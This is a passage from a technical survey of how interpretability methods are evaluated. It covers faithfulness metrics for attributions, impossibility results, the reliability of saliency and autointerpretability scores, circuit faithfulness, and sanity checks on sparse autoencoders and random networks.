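The condition can fail when inputs work in combination. In an invented example, a face detector scores 0.4 from the nose alone, 0.1 from either eye alone, 0.5 from the nose and one eye, 0.9 from both eyes, and 1 from all three. The nose is the best single part, but the two eyes are the best pair. Restoring the nose first gives 0.4, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.63. Restoring the eyes first gives 0.1, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.67. The highest-scoring ranking therefore puts the nose last, even though it is the most informative part by itself.

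Some measures also test the size of the attributions. Yeh and colleagues introduced one called infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how the output will change when the input changes by a random amount *I*:

infidelity = average of [ Σᵢ φᵢ*Iᵢ* − (f(*x*) − f(*x* − *I*)) ]²

A lower infidelity score is better. Yeh and colleagues prove that the optimal explanation depends on how researchers choose to draw *I*, the change to the inputs. If the changes are vanishingly small, the best explanation is the gradient. If *I* removes whole groups of inputs with certain probabilities, the best explanation corresponds to Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. A Shapley value is an input's added effect, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Both the gradient and Shapley values can therefore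 be optimal on infidelity, each with a suitable *I*.

Han and colleagues give a more general warning in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They treat an explanation as a simple model *g* that imitates a complicated one, f, near a particular input. However accurate *g* is for one set of nearby changes, there is another set on which its worst error is at least

d(f, G) = min over *g* in G of the largest error of *g* on any input

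where G is the family of simple models allowed. This is the smallest worst-case error that any member of the family could achieve over all inputs. If f is itself in the family, the bound is zero and the theorem has no force. For a linear explanation of a large network it may be substantial. But the proof finds the input on which *g* does worst and tests changes that lead towards it, and that input could be very far from anything the model will meet in use.

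### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues prove that established measures can contradict one another, using a definition they call rank non-equivalence. Two measures are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Their example has four inputs, each either on or off. The model scores 20 with all four on. Switching off one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. They compare three attributions, and calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the two inputs each attribution ranks highest:

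| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each row does best on one measure. Infidelity here uses single removals, so the top row gets a perfect score on it by listing exactly the four drops in the model's score. But the model scores only 1 when inputs 1 and 2 are present without the other two, so that pair does badly on sufficiency. Input 1 matters a great deal when all the other inputs are present, but very little when only input 2 is. The model is not otherwise unusual, since switching an input on never lowers its score.

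Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to measures sharing the general requirement of faithfulness but filling in its details differently. They reject two other accounts, that researchers disagree about what faithfulness means and that they measure the same quantity with different errors. They support this by rewriting eight measures in a common form that states which inputs the model is tested on, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how the results are combined. The rewritten measures rank explanations exactly as the originals do, but they still define different quantities. On this view, several measures can be legitimate, each for a stated use, and better measurement will not make them agree.

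This argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test different claims. It is less convincing for replacement values, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of value is part of the claim or part of the measurement. For a loan applicant, comparisons with zero income and with average income are both meaningful, and the purpose may favour one. For a photograph, black, grey and noise are usually all meant to remove part of the picture. If they give different rankings, some of them have presumably failed to remove it, so the disagreement on ImageNet looks more like measurement error.

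### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their argument on the notices in which US lenders state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when the decision comes from a complex model. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history. The lender then lists the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

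The reference profile works like a replacement value. The Wells Fargo researchers discussed several profiles and illustrated the method with a strong one, at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. Their stronger argument is that the notice should explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved and help them qualify next time. They also cite an example in the guidance that compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score, but another example there uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a threshold profile without requiring one.

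The right way to divide joint effects is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
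| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the right-hand column also has a flaw. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit for the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice provides reasons for and against the Shapley ranking but no replacement for it. A lender could therefore still decide, to some extent, which true facts the applicant hears about, and could defend either choice as faithful.

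### An impossibility theorem for attribution methods

The results so far concern measures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a limit on the explanations themselves. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a set of comparison inputs.
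- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of simpler parts, the attributions for the whole are the sums of the attributions for the parts.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing as a guide to how a model behaves. The theorem assumes that the family of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

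This can happen in a model with a single input. Suppose its output is 5 on the input in question and 3 on average. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 2. The attribution is the same whether a slight increase in the input would raise the output or lower it, so it doesn't help predict which would happen.

The assumption about rich models matters because both kinds of model have to be possible. It excludes the case where people know the model is linear and can work out its weights from the attributions. For example, if the model is 2*a* + *b*, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the comparison is zeros, then the attributions are 2 and 3. Dividing them by the inputs gives the weights 2 and 1, which predict the effect of any change.

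Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define what they want to know and then test it directly where they can. For example, a user who wants to know what slightly increasing an input does can increase it slightly and run the model again. This is good advice for narrow questions, but it is harder to follow for an auditor who does not yet know which behaviour to worry about.

The theorem also weakens a common defence of attribution methods. Integrated gradients has the attractive property of completeness, and in linear models it gets the best possible deletion score when deleted features are set to zero. Neither fact ensures that its attributions can be used to answer a different question about a more complicated model.

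### How often reversals happen

Most of these proofs establish that a bad case exists, but none shows how common such cases are. In the example at the start, with the average of *a* at zero, the preferred explanation changes only if the average of *b* is above 1. Below that, zeros and averages favour the same explanation. Algebra can't show which side of that threshold real data usually fall on. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem likewise concerns the worst case over a family of models, and the networks developers train may be far from it.

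In principle, insertion should depend on the replacement value as much as deletion does. Picard and colleagues expected this, but they found much less variation in insertion scores on ResNet50.

Their ImageNet test shows that deletion rankings change on real networks. It doesn't measure how often they reverse, and a ranking can change just because two nearly tied methods swap places. To estimate a useful rate of reversals, researchers would have to take models and inputs that people want explained, compare the same pairs of explanations under each plausible measure, and count the reversals too large to be noise. The rate would apply only to the methods and replacement values they included.

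## Studies that repeat the measurement

Researchers can find out how much a test's settings matter in practice by repeating the measurement. They keep the model and the explanation fixed, change something that should not matter, and check whether the score or the ranking stays the same.

Researchers who repeat a measurement must judge which changes in conditions should not affect the result. For example, a heatmap method may be more faithful on photographs of ships than on photographs of frogs, so a difference in its scores could reflect either a real difference or an unreliable measure.

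### Two measures of consistency

Krippendorff's alpha measures how well several raters agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, random ratings give about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

Suppose a deletion test ranks methods A, B and C as 1, 2, 3 on one photograph and as 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences between each method's two ranks are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Across all possible pairs of the six ranks, the average squared difference is 1.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/1.6, or 0.58.

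The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) applies to repeated scores:

ICC = variance between the things measured / (variance between them + variance within each)

If one feature scores 0.2 and 0.4 in two runs and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, the estimated variance is 0.07 between the features and 0.02 within them. The ICC is 0.07/0.09, or 0.78. The estimated ICC can fall below zero when the features' averages differ by less than noise alone would produce. A low ICC can mean that the repeated scores are noisy or that the features hardly differ.

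### Saliency metrics

Psychologists often check whether different raters who give someone the same set of tests reach similar results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to metrics that score heatmaps. They treated the network as the person, the heatmap methods as the tests and each image as a rater. A metric that is reliable in this sense should rank the methods in much the same order on every image.

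They trained one network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four heatmap methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and a version of SHAP. They also included an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network.

Two of their three metrics were versions of AOPC, one deleting the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant first. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the resulting drop in the classifier's score with the pixel's value on the heatmap. They replaced pixels either with the dataset's average colour or with random colours. Leaving out the edge detector, and deleting 100 pixels for AOPC, they obtained these alphas:

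| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in any version of the experiment was 0.48, and that version included the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently because it usually did badly on that metric.

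The two versions of AOPC also produced nearly opposite rankings. The gradient multiplied by the input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant were replaced first. An edge detector cannot explain a network because it uses no information from it, so its success is a clear failure of the metric. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this success to the low values the edge detector gives large areas of flat colour, where substituting an average colour removes little that the network relies on.

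They also correlated the metrics' scores across images, one heatmap method at a time. The single-pixel metric's correlation with most-relevant-first AOPC ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. The correlation between most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first AOPC ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but it should have been negative if the two measured the same quality, because a high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are perturbed first and bad when the least relevant are. Perhaps the network's confidence falls more easily on some images, whichever pixels are perturbed first.

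Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one task, so they present these results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. The alphas are weaker evidence than they look. Each image has its own heatmaps, so the best method may really differ from image to image, and then even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. The reversed rankings and the edge detector's success are harder to reconcile with a reliable metric.

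Later comparisons have been broader. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested 14 methods on eight datasets. They also found that the metrics seemed to measure different things, and that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found that one faithfulness metric's rankings had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with those of other metrics, while two metrics did not correlate with any of the rest. These low correlations need not mean that any metric is noisy, since the metrics may be measuring different things, as Shanklin and colleagues argue.

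### Descriptions of features

Van der Ben and colleagues' study of autointerpretability scores is closer to a true repeat, because they scored the same features several times. They took features from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and varied one step at a time:

- **Text collection:** the Pile (a mixture of sources), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
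- **Random draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
- **Explaining model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

They considered an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
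|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when descriptions were paraphrased, which is desirable in a test of meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which could have inflated the ICCs, but the ICCs were similar (0.80 and 0.87) when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

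The random draw had a much larger effect. One Pythia feature was described in almost the same way in all five draws, as being about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Three of the printed descriptions are identical but scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the passages used for scoring. They describe the score as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt they publish, they ask the judge for one number per passage. If they used that prompt, each score is a correlation over a small set of passages, which can vary widely by chance.

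Detection's low ICCs across draws seem to have another cause. The score can only move in steps of 0.05 because it is based on yes-or-no answers about ten active and ten inactive passages. In the draws, the features' detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 or 0.06, so one changed answer can reorder the features.

Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate. For example, a feature for assembly code may correctly score lower on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found instability even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

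To compare these effects with that of an autoencoder's design, they scored features from three designs and estimated each source's share of the variation. In their detailed results for simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounts for 50%, the text collection for 38% and the design for 2%, though the paper's main text gives 59% for the draw and under 7% for the design. The design's share was highest for detection scores on Apertus, at 15%, compared with 46% for the text collection. A difference between two papers' scores could therefore easily come from their procedures.

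Van der Ben and colleagues used one judging model, one layer of each language model and 100 to 267 features per condition. They call the variance estimates approximate and do not claim that the results generalise to other judges, layers or designs. They recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing autoencoders.

### Circuits

Wang and colleagues found that their name-predicting circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's performance when they replaced the rest of the model in one particular way. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried other ways. The original test replaced the output of whole attention heads, but the proposed circuit also specifies which components pass information to which. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions it specifies, the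 median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did. The score fell when they ignored word positions, and it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average activity that served as the replacement.

The score even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the whole model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

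Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers may look worse than they are, because dividing by the whole model's preference gives a huge percentage whenever that preference is close to zero. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

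Some of this variation comes from differences in what the tests measure rather than from measurement error. Replacing activity with zeros also removes information that is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information. To pass the test with zeros, a circuit must therefore determine both that a name is needed and which name is right, but only the second is required when averages are used.

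Miller and colleagues used tiny models compiled from known programs to show that the correct circuit depends on how connections are removed. In one model, a connection carried only the positions of the characters, which never change between inputs. Replacing its activity with zeros destroyed this information, so the connection counted as part of the circuit. It did not count when activity from another input was swapped in, because the positions stayed the same. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits by swapping activity but checked the results against the circuit defined by zeros, so their three search methods appeared to fail. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when checked against the one defined by swapping.

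Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether an automatic search finds the same circuit twice. They ran searches on three language models and three simple tasks, and measured the overlap between two circuits as

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

To imitate collecting the data again, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples from each dataset, allowing the same example to appear more than once. Circuits from different samples had an average overlap of 0.56. For comparison, two circuits with 20 connections each that share 14 have 26 different connections between them, so their overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. The overlap was 0.79 when the researchers generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

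Entirely new data changed the circuits less than resampling the old data did, which seems odd. This may be partly because a random sample with repeats contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The paraphrasing result also leaves out one of the three tasks.

The search settings could matter even more. On a task about predicting a later year, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a version of Llama. The circuits shared just three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of inputs. Someone who saw either circuit alone could have taken it for the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.071 on the name task, but that result is less telling. The circuits there disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, and unstable results are unsurprising when the search has not found a good circuit.

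Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With the fast approximation that most searches use, it was often larger than the average. More data or better approximations could reduce the added noise, but some connections would still matter on some inputs and not on others. The overlap measure also counts every connection equally, so changes among less important connections could hide a stable core of important ones.

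### When an average is enough

The obvious reply to these results is that researchers rarely rely on one image or one feature. They report averages, and averages can be stable when the individual scores are not. If *r* is the reliability of one rating and the errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychology gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

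With *r* = 0.13, close to one of the alphas for AOPC, an average over 100 images would have a reliability of 0.94. Tomsett and colleagues averaged over 10,000 images, and their margins of error were very narrow.

The same thing can happen with human ratings. For *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five people rated explanations of 30 claims. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.36 for how misleading the explanations were and between 0.10 and 0.13 for three other qualities, but the raters agreed on the ranking of the methods more than chance would predict. This is some evidence for the ranking, although agreement can be statistically significant without being strong.

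Van der Ben and colleagues write that average scores were stable across most conditions, but the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five random draws. If each feature had received its own random passages, averaging over more than 200 features should have cancelled most of that variation. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, with nearly the same averages. The features in a draw probably had something in common, such as the positions of the chosen passages in each feature's list of 100, and averaging can't remove an error that all the scores share.

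Average detection scores were more stable. On Apertus, they ranged only from 0.599 to 0.604 across draws, while the three autoencoder designs averaged 0.700, 0.619 and 0.618. The averages therefore seem able to distinguish between designs even though the scores of single features are unreliable. But the design that scored 0.700 averaged only 0.617 in another of the paper's experiments, which apparently used the same text and explaining model, so the choice of features may account for the gap.

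A stable average is enough for choosing a default heatmap method for a large collection of similar images, or for comparing autoencoders as a whole, if the comparison also holds under other reasonable settings. But a doctor looking at the heatmap for one scan, or a safety team that wants to monitor one feature because its description mentions deception, depends on that particular explanation and needs more than a stable average. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than chance would predict.

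### Consistent scores that are wrong

Saliency metrics can be much more reliable than the ones Tomsett and colleagues tested. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, joined four photographs into a square, two of them from the class to be explained. One of their metrics is the share of positive heatmap values that falls on those two photographs:

precision = positive values on the right photographs / all positive values

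With a ResNet50 classifier, this metric ranked heatmap methods with an alpha of 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.88 on an easy set of cats and sports cars. With a VGG11 classifier, the highest alpha was below 0.6.

Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation could score perfectly by marking a single pixel in one of the right photographs, without telling anyone anything useful. The husky–wolf classifier, which relied on snow, is a more realistic case. In a square with two wolf photographs, a heatmap that wrongly marks the wolves' ears would score 100% every time, as would one that correctly marks the snow.

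Researchers can also make rankings more consistent by changing the classifiers they test on. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changes to how classifiers are trained to raise alpha. That may help someone building a benchmark, but not someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

When two settings give different results, repeating the measurement can't show which is right. Miller and colleagues could explain why zeros and swapped activity gave conflicting results because they had the program from which the model was compiled.

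## Experiments where the right answer is known

Few models come with a program that shows how they work, so researchers create known answers in other ways. They plant a feature, a fact or a mechanism in a model, or randomise a network's weights so that there is nothing to find.

### Diagnosticity

Faithfulness metrics can contradict each other even on a single sentence. For one short film review, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that one metric ranked LIME's explanation best of four and another ranked it worst. To decide which metrics to trust, they proposed a score for the metrics themselves. Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations, *u* and *v*:

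D(F) = P(F ranks *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

A perfect metric scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5.

Calculating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues made *v* by giving every word a random importance, and took *u* from an established attribution method. Because the established methods use the model and the random numbers don't, *u* is very likely more faithful. They proved that if the chance of mislabelling a pair is below ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They assumed that ε is small but could not measure it. If ε were 10%, a measured diagnosticity of 75% could correspond to a true value between 65% and 85%.

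They tested six metrics on three text datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier. The average diagnosticities, in per cent, were:

| Metric | BERT | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity (does probability rise with importance as words are added?) | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation (does removing a more important word do more damage?) | 66.9 | 71.0 |
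| Share of words removed before the answer changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Does removing the top word change the answer? | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did well, and Chan and colleagues recommended them. But the two metrics still rated random numbers above the "faithful" explanations about a quarter of the time, even though these should be easy to tell apart. Researchers mostly use the metrics to choose between two serious methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, which is harder and which this test does not cover. One of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations scores each word by how much the probability drops when that word is removed, which is also what comprehensiveness measures, so comprehensiveness was bound to favour that method.

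The very low figure in the bottom row is misleading because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. A metric that ties on 90% of pairs and is correct on 80% of the rest would have a diagnosticity of only 8%.

Zhao and Aletras (2023) later measured the diagnosticity of normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. The averages were 0.39 and 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Two of their datasets were also in the earlier study, where comprehensiveness scored about 0.75 on both with BERT. The normalised version scored about 0.41. Zhao and Aletras used neither LIME nor the method that removes one word at a time, which may account for some of the gap. The normalised formulas also turn negative drops into zeros, which could create more ties.

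The proposed "soft" versions blank out part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to its importance, instead of deleting whole words. They averaged 0.53 and 0.46, which is clearly better than the versions they replaced but still close to chance.

### Editing the reason for an answer

Random importance scores are easy to generate, but a random string of words isn't an explanation. So for explanations in ordinary language, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits the models. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy, so a good metric applied to that copy should score it higher than "Rihanna is a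 lawyer".

Besides fact-checking, they built tasks on analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. In the main experiments they made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations instead of letting the models write them. They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Several of the metrics corrupt an explanation that the model gives before its answer and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Another, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. Some of the results were:

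| Metric | Fact-checking (Qwen / Gemma) | Counting (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the explanation short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 |
| Add mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 |

Across all four tasks, metrics with graded scores produced 48 results, of which 29 were above 0.5 but only four were above 0.61. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, beating chance significantly in five of its eight tests. Yes-or-no metrics scored close to zero because of ties. On fact-checking with Qwen, replacing the explanation with dots scored 0.01 as a yes-or-no test and 0.82 as a graded one.

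These results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable, as text, for each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. The analogy results, which include CC-SHAP's highest score of 0.94, are therefore hard to interpret. The check is imperfect even where it succeeded, because when the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, a sentence repeating this will be predictable whether or not the model used the fact to answer.

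The several-step task has only 200 examples, so a metric needed to score about 0.57 to beat chance significantly, and none did. On fact-checking, which gives the firmest evidence, the same metric scored 0.82 on one model and 0.28 on the other. A researcher could not predict from these results how it would score on a third model.

### Planted features and circuits

Researchers can also plant a known answer to test heatmaps. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou and colleagues reassigned the labels in a dataset so that the original content no longer predicted them. They then altered the inputs to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to some photographs. A classifier that does well on such data must be using the alteration, so a correct heatmap should mark it. Zhou and colleagues found shortcomings in saliency maps, attention and rationales.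 The study tested explanation methods, but the same data could validate a deletion score, by checking whether it ranks heatmaps that mark the watermark above those that don't.

Circuits are harder to plant. Models compiled from a program have known circuits but very unusual weights. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers that also have known circuits, but whose weights look more like those of a normal model. Each was trained by gradient descent, with a training objective that rewarded following a chosen circuit and penalised any influence from components outside it.

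MIB, a larger benchmark from 2025, makes comparisons fair by giving competing methods the same models and tasks. For most of its circuit tasks nobody knows the true circuit, so it scores circuits by how well they preserve the model's behaviour. It also includes an InterpBench model, whose circuit is known, and only that case can show whether preserving behaviour is a valid test of a circuit. In a separate track, methods have to find where a model stores a specified quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this track than the model's raw units.

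For sparse autoencoders, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the language model with artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. An autoencoder that works as intended should find the 3,200 directions. They compared this with a common measure of reconstruction:

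explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the data)

When every direction was equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one design found three out of 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

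The 7–9% figure makes the result look worse than it is, because it counts very rare directions equally with common ones. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of directions account for at least half of all activity. The test with equally common directions doesn't have this problem, and it shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

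The usual objection to planted answers is that a mechanism built by researchers may not resemble one that a network learns. Korznikov and colleagues' results support this objection. TopK's large advantage seemed to disappear on a real language model, and they concluded that the advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. They also argue that more realistic data could only make the task harder. That is less certain, because their artificial data has one active direction for every five dimensions, while a typical autoencoder in their real experiments has one active feature for every 14. Researchers have also trained language models with hidden objectives for auditors to find, which is closer to the problem safety teams face.

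A failure on planted data is informative if the planted case is easier than the real one. Success is weaker evidence, because real models may contain kinds of mechanisms that nobody thought to plant.

### Heatmaps of random networks

Researchers can test a method on a randomised network without deciding what a realistic mechanism looks like. The best-known test of this kind comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should change when randomisation destroys that learning. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines of objects, changed very little when the upper layers were randomised.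 Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that guided backpropagation's heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector.

Plausibility ratings would have missed the problem this result exposed, since crisp outlines look convincing. But in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the check's results depend partly on the task. If a picture shows a single object on a plain background, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both highlight the object, because nothing else in the picture could affect the output much. The maps would then be similar because of the pictures, not because of a defect in the method.

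Binder and colleagues raised two further problems with the check in 2023. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact, and units that were strongly active there tend to keep a large influence on the output, so a correct explanation should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps pass easily, because a map of fresh random noise changes completely every time. This is a serious flaw if researchers use the check to rank methods. Passing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, although failing is still a reason for suspicion.

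### Descriptions of features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to autointerpretability scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of them. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and replaced the other weights in the same way. They also used the models as they were before training.

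For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, and fuzzing measured whether the descriptions picked out the right tokens. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped with the largest Pythia model. With the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that these scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. A study of chess-playing models also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So the failure to distinguish trained networks from random ones isn't universal, but it appears in the larger language models, which are closer to the ones people want to monitor.

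A random network can score well because it still receives real text. It turns the word "snow" into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on "snow". The description "the word snow" is then correct, and its high score is warranted. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, which confirmed that this consistency matters.

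Simple algebra shows how the structure can survive. Suppose an input *x* is a combination of a few active features *z*, so that *x* = D*z*. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W*x* = (WD)*z*

The same features stay active, and only their directions change. Real networks have other steps between the multiplications, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments these steps also kept the data sparse and sometimes made it sparser.

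The trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*

Here *pₜ* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature active on one token has an H of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an H of 3. In trained models H rose in the later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks H was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

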